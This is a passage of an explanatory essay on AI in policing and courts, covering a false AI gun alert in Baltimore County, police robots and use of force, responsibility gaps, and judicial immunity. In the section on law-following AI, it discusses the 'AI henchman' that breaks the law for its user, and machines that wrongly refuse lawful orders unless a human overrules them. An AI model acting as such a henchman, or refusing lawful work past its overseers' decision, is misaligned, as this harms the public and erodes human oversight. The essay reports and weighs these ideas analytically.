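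An AI alert can lead to a police search even after human reviewers have cancelled it. On 20 October 2025, a system that scanned camera footage for guns flagged a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the boy and searched him, but found no weapon. Omnilert, the company behind the system, said that the process had worked as intended, because it was meant to pass possible threats to humans for quick verification.

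The software left the decision to people, and the reviewers correctly cancelled the alert. But the cancellation did not reach the person who was about to act, and the process allowed the call to the police to go ahead without it. The officers were then responding to a suspicion that the reviewers no longer held. Very few of the people in view of a school camera are carrying a gun, so even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms, and the police need to know that before they draw their weapons.

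No police robot in the United States conducts stops by itself. If one ever did, Isaacs and colleagues would keep the rules that constrain officers, such as the need for suspicion and the limit on how long a stop may last, because an unjustified detention is just as harmful when a robot carries it out. They are more doubtful about the rules that empower officers. An officer who reasonably suspects that a person is armed may pat down that person's outer clothing for weapons. This power exists to keep the officer safe, so there is little need for it when an operator controls a robot from a distance.

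Some police powers protect several people at once, so lawmakers would have to divide those powers when deciding what a robot may do. After an arrest in a home, for example, officers may quickly search for anyone dangerous hiding there. The search protects the officers and may also protect others in the house. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that a robot might be allowed to make the search only if there is reason to believe that other people are present.

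### Force when the officer cannot die

Two Supreme Court cases set the basic American rules on police force. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned a policeman who shot an unarmed 15-year-old as he fled from a burglary. The court held that police may use deadly force to stop a suspect from escaping only if they have good reason to believe that he poses a serious threat of death or injury to them or to others. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) covers force more generally. Courts must ask whether the force was reasonable from the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene", without hindsight, and must allow for the split-second judgements that officers often make in tense and uncertain situations.

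This test is hard to apply to a machine. In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh (2016) points out that courts defer to officers partly because people make mistakes under stress and partly because officers fear for their lives. Neither reason applies to a robot, and she asks whether the law should therefore let robots use force in fewer circumstances than humans. It should, if those are the reasons for the deference. An officer who mistakes a phone for a gun may have had half a second to decide whether he was about to die. A robot could wait to see what the object was, at the risk of some damage to itself.

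When no officer is in danger, most of the case for self-defence disappears. Joh imagines a suspect who starts shooting at the robot that has detained him. If the robot is only property, it should not shoot back, because the law values life over property. In Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop*, the ethicist Jenkins likewise said that the argument for lethal force is much weaker, and may vanish, if only a robot is under threat.

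People already debate whether the law should punish cruelty to robots as it punishes cruelty to animals, and Joh does not entirely rule out letting a robot use proportionate, non-lethal force to prevent its own destruction, if a human authorises it. But a city can buy another robot, so saving one would be a poor reason to risk injuring someone. Even weapons that police call less lethal can kill, and Joh cites at least 48 deaths in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers.

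Defending other people can still justify deadly force. If a gunman is firing at a crowd, *Garner* permits deadly force to stop him, whether or not an officer is in danger. An attack on a robot can also be evidence of a threat to people, for instance if the robot is blocking the door to a room full of hostages. In both cases the justification is the danger to people nearby, and somebody has to judge how serious that danger is.

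### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot to kill a man, the first known case in American policing. Micah Johnson had shot and killed five officers and was in a standoff with police. Officers attached a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb disposal robot, moved it close to him and detonated the charge. They controlled the robot remotely, and it could not make decisions of its own.

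Dallas is therefore an example of a new weapon, not of a machine deciding to kill. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, said afterwards that it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer uses a firearm or a remote-controlled robot. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, published a comment comparing the command that set off the bomb to a sniper pulling a trigger and concluding that the lines of liability were the same.

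The distance may still affect whether the force was necessary. A writer on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva observed that a robot that can carry a bomb can usually carry tear gas or a stun grenade. If officers can try those first without exposing themselves, it is harder to argue that they had no alternative to killing. Whether the Dallas police had an alternative depends on what equipment they had and what Johnson could still do to others.

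In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a policy that would have let police use robots for lethal force in extreme emergencies. The board reversed the decision about a week later after a public backlash. People objected even though the robots were remote-controlled and a human would have made any decision to kill.

### Could a machine recognise a threat?

A machine that decided when to use force would need a rule and a way to tell when the rule applied. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, takes the position of an engineer who has to build such a machine. The engineer's first problem is that American states and police departments have different rules on force, and many fall short of the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990). The UN principles permit firearms only against grave dangers, such as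 an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are not enough. Asaro considers it irresponsible to build the weaker American standards into a machine.

The second problem is identifying a threat, which a machine must do even under the stricter standard. A hand moving towards a pocket may be reaching for a gun or for the identity card an officer has just asked to see. A gun may be a toy. Someone who ignores a shouted order may be deaf or having a seizure. People disagree even about what they see on film. At the trial of the Los Angeles officers who beat Rodney King in 1991, defence experts went through the video frame by frame and presented a movement of his ankle as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. An engineer who trains a machine on examples of threatening behaviour has to decide whether to label such a movement as a threat.

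In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a report on autonomous weapons in war and policing, Human Rights Watch argued that such machines could not read the subtle cues that show whether force is necessary, weigh whether it is proportionate, or calm a frightened person. It also argued that a machine that kills people on the basis of sensor data treats them as objects and so violates their dignity, an objection that better software would not remove.

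The first part of this argument could weaken as technology improves, since a future system might read gestures better than a tired officer does. Supporters of police robots also have a good reply to it. When a robot takes an officer's place, nobody on the police side is at risk, so there is no pressure to shoot first. Isaacs and colleagues report the claim that fear and stress impair officers' judgement, and that a robot would let police hold their fire when a situation is ambiguous. A machine that sometimes misreads a gesture could still kill fewer people than officers do if it could wait for better evidence.

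However, the operator of a remote-controlled robot is not in danger either, and can wait just as long. So the reply supports sending a robot in place of an officer, but not taking the decision away from a human. To justify removing the human, someone would have to show that the operator makes the outcome worse, perhaps because the connection is too slow or because operators become callous.

Isaacs and colleagues warn that officers may become callous, using force more readily against a figure on a screen than against someone standing in front of them. They quote a military drone pilot who compared his job to a video game. But they also note that several officers watching the same screen in a calm room might restrain each other. American police have rarely used robots for force, so there is little evidence for either effect.

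### Rules that would keep the human

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has proposed a set of rules for American lawmakers. The Policing Project's *Force* calls for a moratorium on robotic force of any kind, including less-lethal weapons and physical threats. Under the proposed rules, a robot also could not deliberately touch people without their consent or block their way, for example by parking in front of the cyclist to stop her. The exceptions are protecting someone during a search and rescue operation and keeping people away from a hazard.

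The moratorium is meant to be temporary. The Policing Project says it is needed because oversight of the police is too weak at present and there is too little research on how armed robots affect people. A task force could study the subject and recommend safeguards. Opponents of the moratorium point to emergencies such as a mass shooting, in which an armed robot might save lives. The Policing Project answers that a lack of rules could hurt opponents' interests too, because one badly handled deployment could turn the public against all police robots, including those used for rescue.

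The companion rules in the Policing Project's *Accountability* cover unarmed robots. Human operators would decide where a robot patrols and how it interacts with people, and an audit log would automatically record their commands. The robot could avoid obstacles by itself, but only a human could hold a two-way conversation through it, and they would first have to give their name and agency. Public officials would audit the police's use of robots, and vendors would have to support their marketing claims with data.

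The Hangzhou robots would break several of these rules. They answer pedestrians' questions with a language model and choose whom to warn without an officer. The rules allow general announcements that involve no conversation, but a People's Daily reporter saw a robot tell one person, "the gentleman in black", to reverse behind the line. Requiring an officer for that may seem excessive. A rule that separated harmless reminders from anything that creates a record about a person would let the robots keep asking people to wear helmets, but would require a human where a mistake could have consequences.

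### Officers who say no

An officer can see a cyclist run a red light, decide that the road was empty and let her go. Legislators have always set penalties knowing that police would miss or overlook most offences. Isaacs and colleagues warn that robots could come close to perfect enforcement, which few people would want for every law. They suggest programming in some leeway, such as ticketing a parked car only after 15 minutes, or reducing penalties that lawmakers set high because few offenders were caught. Such leeway replaces part of an officer's discretion, but someone has to think of each exception in advance.

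Officers can also refuse orders. The UN's *Basic Principles* tell governments not to punish police who refuse an order to use force that would breach the principles. Under the same principles, officers who kill or seriously hurt someone cannot plead obedience if they knew the order was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse it. Many officers have obeyed such orders anyway. But a minister who wants the police to fire on a peaceful protest needs many people to go along with it, and any of them might refuse, warn a journalist or testify later. If machines did the work, he might need only the few people who control them.

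O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a replacement for this check in *Law-Following AI*. They define AI agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it breaks the law whenever this benefits its user, and warn that a government staffed by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny. They argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, and that developers should design them to refuse illegal instructions. For high-stakes uses, especially in government, anyone who wants to deploy an agent would first have to demonstrate that it follows the law.

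Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because language models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. They are unsure which laws an agent should have to follow, and they would consider letting it take some legal risks. They set robotics aside, so applying their proposal to a police robot extends it beyond what they argue for.

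It would work best against orders that are plainly illegal. A robot told to fire tear gas into someone's home because he criticised the mayor could tell from the instruction alone that the order was illegal. This would be valuable because these are the orders an abusive government most needs its officers to obey.

It would help much less with ordinary police work. *Graham* requires force to be reasonable, and even judges with months to consider a case disagree about what that means. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many legal rules depend on human concepts, such as intent, that do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems, and that lawmakers wrote most rules without machines' speed and scale in mind. A machine that applies the law correctly can still charge the wrong cyclist if the face match is false.

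A machine that refuses also differs from a person who does. O'Keefe and colleagues, quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), say that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, assumes that agents have their own duty to obey the law and remain accountable for breaking it. Unlike a human agent, a machine cannot be sent to prison, so its duty could be enforced only through its design and through penalties for the people who build or deploy it. Those people may be hard to penalize when they work for the state, because immunity rules often protect officials. O'Keefe and colleagues give this as a reason to build obedience to the law into government systems from the start.

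The design needs to be checked, and *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for doing this before an agent receives any government power. A test could give the machine thousands of unlawful orders, some disguised as lawful, and count how many it carries out. But a police force could change the software after it passed, or feed it false facts that make an unlawful order look legal. The idea of law-following AI is still at an early stage, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

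A machine that can refuse orders will sometimes refuse a lawful one, perhaps while someone is in danger, so somebody must be able to overrule it. If the police chief has that power, he can also overrule a correct refusal, and the machine is no longer a check on unlawful orders. Giving the power to a judge would preserve the check, but the judge could take too long in an emergency. One compromise would be to let a named officer overrule the machine, but require that officer to carry out the order in person. A human would then have to be willing to do it and could be prosecuted if it was a crime.

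## Is anyone to blame for a harm the machine chose?

When an officer carries out an unlawful order in person, a court knows whom to blame. But if a machine harms an innocent person by mistake, and everyone who built and used it acted sensibly, there may be nobody to blame. This is called a responsibility gap. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the idea for machines that learn.

### Knowledge and control

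The argument starts from the premise that a person is responsible for what she does only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. Philosophers usually call these the knowledge and control conditions.

With ordinary machines, the conditions determine who is to blame. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible, because the manual explained what it would do and so gave her control over it. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, someone who burns her house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Sometimes nobody is to blame. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, when his radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss and doesn't blame him.

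Matthias then imagines a rover that learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has covered and estimates of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. It too falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. It would be unfair to blame either of them, because neither had enough knowledge or control, and there is no one else to hold responsible.

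A neural network does not store what it has learned as rules that people can read, so its makers can only check it by testing it on examples. And a system that learns by trial and error while in use must make errors to learn. Matthias concludes from this that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept harms that it cannot fairly blame on anyone.

His rover kept learning after it left its makers. A court could instead freeze its software after testing. The makers still couldn't predict the verdict in a particular case, but they could measure how often the system was wrong. Suppose tests show that it convicts five innocent people in every 1,000 cases, and the court uses it for 100,000 cases a year. Anyone who has read the test report knows that it will convict about 500 innocent people a year, even though nobody can know that the cyclist will be one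 of them.

Knowing the risk is often enough for blame. If a factory owner knows that one gas canister in 1,000 leaks and sells them all without a warning, people will blame him when one explodes, even though he could not have known which one would leak. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote about a lift that learns, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers. So his argument is most convincing for errors that no reasonable test would have revealed.

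### Weapons and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines a weapon that chooses its own targets and kills people it should have spared. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commander and the machine, and rejects all three. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He argues that the commander did not choose the target, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Unlike Matthias, Sparrow thinks armies should not use such machines, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it.

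Sparrow's argument could be extended to courts. If a state may convict people only when somebody is responsible for its mistakes, it may not let a machine convict. But human courts also make mistakes for which nobody is to blame, as when two honest witnesses pick out the wrong cyclist and a careful magistrate believes them. Few people would close the courts for that reason. Anyone who wants to ban machine judges on Sparrow's grounds has to explain why a blameless error is worse when a machine makes it.

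John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) argues that after a harm people want someone who deserves it to be punished, and that a robot may leave them with no fit target. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) points out that anger at a car that breaks down is clearly out of place, but treats anger at an AI system as a harder case because such systems can seem like agents. The convicted cyclist may well be furious with the face matcher, but scrapping it would not give her the retribution she wants.

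Danaher's point is psychological, so it does not show that anyone deserves punishment. He even saw an opportunity here for people who want criminal law to focus less on retribution. The danger is that the public will find a scapegoat.

### Four gaps in the cyclist's case

Blame is only one kind of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, and argue that AI can open a gap in each. They think this can happen even when the machine doesn't learn, as in a large bureaucracy that uses fairly simple software.

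Matthias was writing about culpability, or blame. Suppose the company tested its face matcher thoroughly, the police followed its advice on how close a match had to be, and the false match came from an odd combination of street lighting and camera angle that no one had reason to test. Everyone involved would then have a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if such excuses become routine, people will have less reason to be careful and victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

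Moral accountability is the everyday duty to give other people reasons for what one does, whether or not they are looking for someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to her patient. The cyclist might phone the police and ask why they think she was the rider. The officer who answers would like to help, but he can see only a match score. Software that shows how it reached its results might help him, but he would also need time to look into her case and a reason to do so.

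Public accountability is the duty Bovens described, applied to public bodies. AI can move discretion from officials to data analysts and IT experts, often at private companies, whose work is harder for the public to examine. In the cyclist's case, someone had to set the score at which the system names a suspect. A lower threshold catches more offenders but accuses more innocent people. Choosing the threshold is therefore a policy decision, and a contractor's analyst may have made it by leaving the default setting unchanged.

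This gap can remain even when it is clear who is to blame. Suppose an engineer confesses that he knew the matcher failed in the dark, and the company dismisses him. The cyclist now has someone to blame, but the police still have to explain their own conduct. A parliamentary committee still can't find out why the police bought the system without testing it at night, who accepted the threshold, or how many other people it misidentified, because the contract keeps the data secret and no official understood the system.

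Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm before it happens. A gap opens when people do not recognise that duty, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. For example, the system may go untested at night because the company assumes that the police will check each match, the police assume that the court will, and the court's managers assume that the company tested everything.

A failure of this kind can mean that someone is to blame for a harm that seemed to be no one's fault. If testing at night was somebody's job and she skipped it, her ignorance of the flaw is no excuse. If it was nobody's job, whoever divided up the work may be at fault.

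### How blame goes astray

People who have behaved badly may still escape blame. One reason is the problem of many hands, which Bovens described for large organisations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci show that a crash involving a partly automated car can have many contributors, each of whom can blame the others: the driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

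More parties can influence a system built from language models. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that an AI agent's behaviour may result from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and material from other agents or the outside world. If a machine judge of this kind convicted the wrong woman, the cause might be the developer's instructions, the court's instructions, or a line in the police file.

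The problem of many hands and Matthias's responsibility gap need different remedies. Where many people contributed to a harm, a good record of who did what might show that one of them was careless. For the learning rover, even a perfect record would show only that everyone had acted reasonably.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The human nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a harm they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside.

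One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

The officer who has 18 seconds to approve each charge is in a similar position. If he approves the cyclist's charge, his name will be on it, and the public will have the culprit that Danaher says it wants. But someone else chose his workload, and he may have had no way to check the match. It would be fair to blame him if he had the time, information and authority to stop the charge but didn't bother. Without these, requiring a human's approval fills the responsibility gap only by making that person a scapegoat.

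### Does the gap exist, and can people fill it?

Some philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility is a flexible set of practices that includes more than blame. When blame is inappropriate, people can still demand explanations, make someone put things right, or correct and restrict the machine itself. The cyclist could ask the police to explain the match, cancel her conviction and switch the matcher off.

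These responses are useful, and a victim may care about them more than about blame. But a mechanic also corrects a faulty brake, without holding it responsible. Tigard shows that there is plenty to do after a machine causes harm, but Matthias asked whether anyone deserves blame for it, and Tigard does not show that anyone does. They disagree partly about what the word "gap" means.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges the pessimists differently, by asking them to say more clearly when responsibility gaps occur and why they would be bad. If no one acted wrongly, perhaps there is no reason to regret that no one is to blame, just as people do not look for a culprit after every earthquake.

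That seems right about blame, but a conviction differs from an earthquake because the state imposes it on purpose and in its own name. Even if no official is to blame, the cyclist can reasonably expect the state to explain the mistake and undo it. So Königs gives a good reason to worry less about the culpability gap, but not about the gap in public accountability.

Trystan Goetze argues in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that the people who build autonomous systems should take responsibility for the harm those systems cause, even though they may not be at fault. He calls their connection to the harm "moral entanglement" and argues that it makes them vicariously responsible, meaning responsible for something they did not do themselves. Similarly, parents whose small child breaks a neighbour's window apologise and pay for the glass, even if they were watching the child carefully.

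Sparrow also used parents as an analogy, but to excuse the programmers. The right version depends on how much control the makers keep. A company that updates its face matcher every week resembles the parent of a small child. An engineer who wrote one part of it and left five years ago does not, and it is unclear how much responsibility she should take. Goetze's proposal also concerns computing professionals, whereas the power to convict belongs to the state. If anyone is entangled with a wrongful conviction, the ministry that decided to let a machine convict people surely is.

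Nyholm and Lang, writing about opaque AI in healthcare, propose that the people involved voluntarily accept some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. They argue that this would make it permissible to use such systems to treat patients. A hospital that did this would at least give an injured patient someone to turn to.

But people can decline to take responsibility, and are most likely to do so when the harm is serious. A law could require a named official to accept it before the system goes into use, though this would no longer be voluntary, and the official could become another crumple zone if she had no power to change the system or shut it down. Besides, the argument is about medicine, where a patient can often refuse treatment. A defendant cannot refuse to be tried, so a promise to take responsibility does less to justify using an opaque machine on her.

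### Meaningful human control

While the other replies mostly deal with what people should do after a harm, meaningful human control is meant to prevent responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci build on a 2018 account by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions for such control.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Suppose the cyclist proves she was at work, but the machine court cannot take an alibi into account. The court then fails this condition, even if a human watches every case on a screen.

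The *tracing* condition requires that somebody in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects. That person need not be the one closest to the machine, so a human in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. The officer with 18 seconds per charge has very little control over the system, while a system that runs without approvals could in theory be under plenty of human control.

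Both conditions are hard to satisfy. The police want to clear cases quickly, Parliament wants people to stop at red lights, and the cyclist wants the court to consider her alibi, so someone has to decide which of these reasons takes priority. A neural network may also be so opaque that nobody understands it well enough to meet the tracing condition.

In that case, the theory implies that the state should not use the system. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, objects that trying to keep control over a machine risks losing the benefits of automation. That could be a serious loss in a hospital with no specialist, but slower cases seem acceptable in a court that fines cyclists. A harder problem is that a system could satisfy both conditions and still convict an innocent person, because even careful people who understand their machine can be unlucky.

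### Is switching it on the culpable act?

Calderonio thinks that Sparrow looked for the culpable act in the wrong place. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a human presses the start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots change the car's design to work around it without being told to. Calderonio argues that they were still carrying out a process that a human had started. In the same way, the commander in Sparrow's example chose to activate the autonomous weapon and knew that it could make mistakes. Calderonio concludes that the commander had enough control and foresight to be a proper target of blame.

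He also rejects the comparison with grown-up children. Unlike a child, he argues, an AI system never entirely leaves the care of its users, because it always needs a human to activate it and give it input. This argument is less convincing for systems that run for months after a single command, although somebody can usually still switch them off.

Calderonio is right that the choice to use the machine matters, but his argument would also blame anyone who opens an ordinary courtroom. That person knows the court will convict some innocent people, and those convictions would not happen if it never opened. Causing a foreseeable harm is culpable only if the person had no adequate justification for taking the risk. Matthias allows for this when he discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He notes that a society may accept a risky technology because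 it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

Whether the machine's error rate justifies its use depends on the alternative. Suppose it wrongly convicts five people in every 1,000 cases and hears 100,000 cases a year. If magistrates would wrongly convict eight in every 1,000, the machine spares 300 innocent people a year, and its error rate alone is a weak reason to blame a minister for using it. If magistrates would wrongly convict only two, the machine convicts 300 more innocent people a year, and the minister needs a very good excuse. These numbers are invented, and real rates are hard to measure because most wrongful convictions never come to light. But ignorance of the machine's error rate does not excuse a minister who could have tested it and chose not to.

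There may be reasons to prefer a human judge even when a machine makes fewer mistakes, and a minister who ignored them might be at fault. But if he weighed them honestly and tested the system properly, he is not to blame merely because it made an error. The remaining gap in responsibility is then about as large as when a careful magistrate believes two mistaken witnesses.

The cyclist wants someone to answer for convicting her, but the minister would be to blame for something slightly different. He gambled with the liberty of everyone the machine tried, and that was just as reckless before it convicted anybody. He also may not have acted alone, since Parliament passed the law and a procurement team picked the product.

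### A theorem about shared responsibility

Most of this debate relies on examples and intuitions. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, instead try to prove mathematically that responsibility sometimes cannot be fully assigned. They imagine dividing responsibility for an outcome into shares among the people and AI agents involved, and state four rules (axioms) that any fair division must follow:

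- *Attributability.* Nobody gets a share unless their action affected the outcome.
- *Foreseeability.* Nobody's share may be larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome when they acted.
- *Non-vacuity.* At least one participant gets a share above some minimum, so that responsibility does not dissolve into tiny fragments.
- *Completeness.* The shares add up to 100%.

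The theorem applies to systems in which humans and machines influence one another in a feedback loop. It uses a measure of each machine's autonomy, which is the fraction of its behaviour that its supervisor would not approve multiplied by the fraction of its information that the supervisor cannot know. A machine with fractions of 0.9 and 0.8 has an autonomy of 0.72.

For the proof, let *A* be the autonomy of the least autonomous machine in the loop, and *n* the number of participants. Under the model's assumptions, no participant can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*. The foreseeability rule limits each participant's share to that probability, so the shares together cannot exceed *n*(1 − *A*). If *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than 1, and the shares cannot add up to 100%.

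With three participants, some responsibility belongs to no one once the machine's autonomy exceeds about 0.67. At an autonomy of 0.7, each participant can carry at most 30% of the responsibility, or 90% in total, which leaves 10% that belongs to no one. The threshold is 0.5 with two participants and 0.9 with ten. Tibebu and Shemtaga stress that adding audits or oversight boards does not help unless they also reduce the machine's autonomy.

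A lone machine judge does not meet the theorem's conditions. It receives a file and issues a verdict, so influence runs in one direction, without a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider such systems governable, however autonomous the machine is.

A feedback loop could develop later if prosecutors learn which charges the machine accepts and change what they send it, while the machine adapts to the new files. If the machine's autonomy were 0.72, it and the prosecutor could each carry at most 28% of the responsibility, leaving 44% assigned to neither. But the model describes interaction within one period of analysis, so a machine that engineers retrain once a year might not count as part of such a loop.

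The model lets machines hold shares, so a division could follow all four rules and still assign most of the responsibility for the cyclist's conviction to the software. That would not help her, because software has nothing that a penalty could take away.

The foreseeability rule is also much too strict. If a drunk driver has a 1% chance of killing someone on the way home and does so, the rule limits his share of the responsibility to 1%. Almost everyone would call him fully to blame, because he took a serious risk for no good reason. Under the same rule, a minister who installs a machine judge that wrongly convicts 0.5% of defendants could carry no more than 0.5% of the responsibility for a wrongful conviction. If the police and the manufacturer had the same foresight, the three would together carry at most 1.5%, and nearly all the responsibility would be left unassigned even without a loop.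 Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this by assuming that the participants' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 100%, which need not be true of rare errors.

The proof also gives no share to anyone outside the loop, because it concerns outcomes that only those inside can affect. In a real court, the ministry that sets the standard for conviction also affects the verdicts.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the result on 3,000 simulated systems and found no exceptions. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the model is internally consistent, not that real institutions work this way. They suggest solving the problem by holding groups responsible, because the impossibility result no longer holds if only the group as a whole needs to have affected the outcome.

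### What people who work with AI say

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) sorts the obstacles to accountability into nine categories and 20 themes. It draws on 15 academic papers and a reanalysis of 27 interviews with AI professionals, who had an average of six years' experience. Thirteen were technical, seven legal and seven "sociotechnical", a group that included researchers on responsible AI.

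Of the 248 interview passages that Nguyen and colleagues coded, 47 were about "many hands", the spreading of responsibility within an organisation or between several. One machine learning engineer compared AI developers to an aircraft manufacturer that blames a supplier for a failed part. Another engineer said that in ordinary software one can trace a fault to a particular line of code, but with AI "it is difficult to point the finger at someone".

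Unclear or conflicting regulation was the most common single theme in the interviews, with 38 passages. Another 20 passages described people who build or operate AI without knowing the professional standards that apply to them. None of the 15 papers mentioned this lack of knowledge. It is close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mean by a gap in active responsibility, and training could reduce it.

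"Nominal responsibility", in which someone is formally in charge but has no authority to intervene, resembles Elish's crumple zone. It came up in only three passages from the interviews and three from the literature. These counts show how much material supports the theme, not how common the problem is, because the original interviews were about AI accountability in general and the interviewers did not ask systematically about each obstacle.

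The study is also limited because the researchers recruited people through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and one of them coded all the transcripts, although the team discussed the results. They caution that the findings may not apply to criminal justice, which has its own rules. Interviews are good evidence of how professionals see the problem, but they cannot establish that nobody is to blame when a machine causes harm.

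Nguyen and colleagues claim that some arrangements of people, machines and institutions make accountability impossible "regardless of effort", by which they mean effort within the existing arrangement. They say a clear division of responsibilities can solve some of the problems, and new rules or incentives could solve most of the others. But no reform can make a present-day AI system experience punishment or remorse. For such cases, they suggest restricting the use of the machine or making humans liable even when they were not at fault.

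## Who can be made to answer in law?

The cyclist can still be compensated despite a responsibility gap, because liability does not always require blame. Employers, for example, routinely pay for harm their staff cause at work, even if they hired carefully. If the cyclist loses, the more likely reason is that the law protects the particular defendant she chose to sue.

She could sue the police, the company that made the face matcher, the people who run the court or, if the law ever allowed it, the machine. Getting her conviction overturned is a separate and easier matter, because on appeal she only has to show that the verdict was wrong. To win damages, she has to show that a particular defendant owes them to her.

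### Suing the judge

In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada considered whether a litigant can sue a judge for leaving a decision to AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, had filed five motions in a family case before state judge Mari Parlade. She denied them together as frivolous because they lacked a "memorandum of points and authorities", which the local rules require. According to Yona, in *No Can Sue*, Phillips replied that the phrase was there, though not in capital letters, and that anyone who looked would have seen it. He concluded that the judge had relied entirely on AI. The missed phrase is thin evidence for that. A crude text search might miss a phrase in lower case, but so might a hurried clerk, and a modern language model probably would not.

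American judges have absolute immunity from damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones. The exceptions are acts that are not judicial and acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Phillips argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegated everything had no jurisdiction. Judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments and dismissed the case for good.

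The court applied a four-part test, which Berman (2026) sets out in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies*. The test asks whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealings with the judge in her official capacity. These questions concern the kind of act and its setting, not how the judge reached her decision, so it made no difference whether she had thought about the motions at all.

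The court held only that Phillips could not sue Parlade over her alleged use of AI, even if his allegations were true. It did not hold that judges may lawfully leave rulings to a machine. Judge Navarro never decided whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman notes that no fact in the decision supports the claim that she had. Phillips's suit was also a poor test of the principle. It was at least his tenth federal suit over state court matters, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), and he cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction.

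A better-argued case would probably end the same way. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court gave immunity to a judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. He held no hearing and appointed no lawyer for the girl, who thought she was having her appendix out. Under that case's rule, quoted in *Edwards v. Coury*, an act is judicial if "it is a function normally performed by a judge" and the parties dealt with the judge in that capacity. Since the immunity applies even to alleged bribery, it surely also covers a ruling copied from a chatbot.

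Courts justify this immunity by saying that judges who feared a lawsuit from every losing party might decide timidly, and that appeals can correct their mistakes. Phillips could still appeal to a state court, ask a higher court for an order such as a writ of mandamus, or raise the matter in disciplinary proceedings, as the law professor Eugene Volokh notes in Reason. An appeal could undo the ruling, but appeal judges usually examine whether a ruling was right rather than how much thought went into it. Even though Parlade is immune from liability, a disciplinary body could ask how she had worked and impose consequences if she had delegated the decision, but it would not compensate Phillips.

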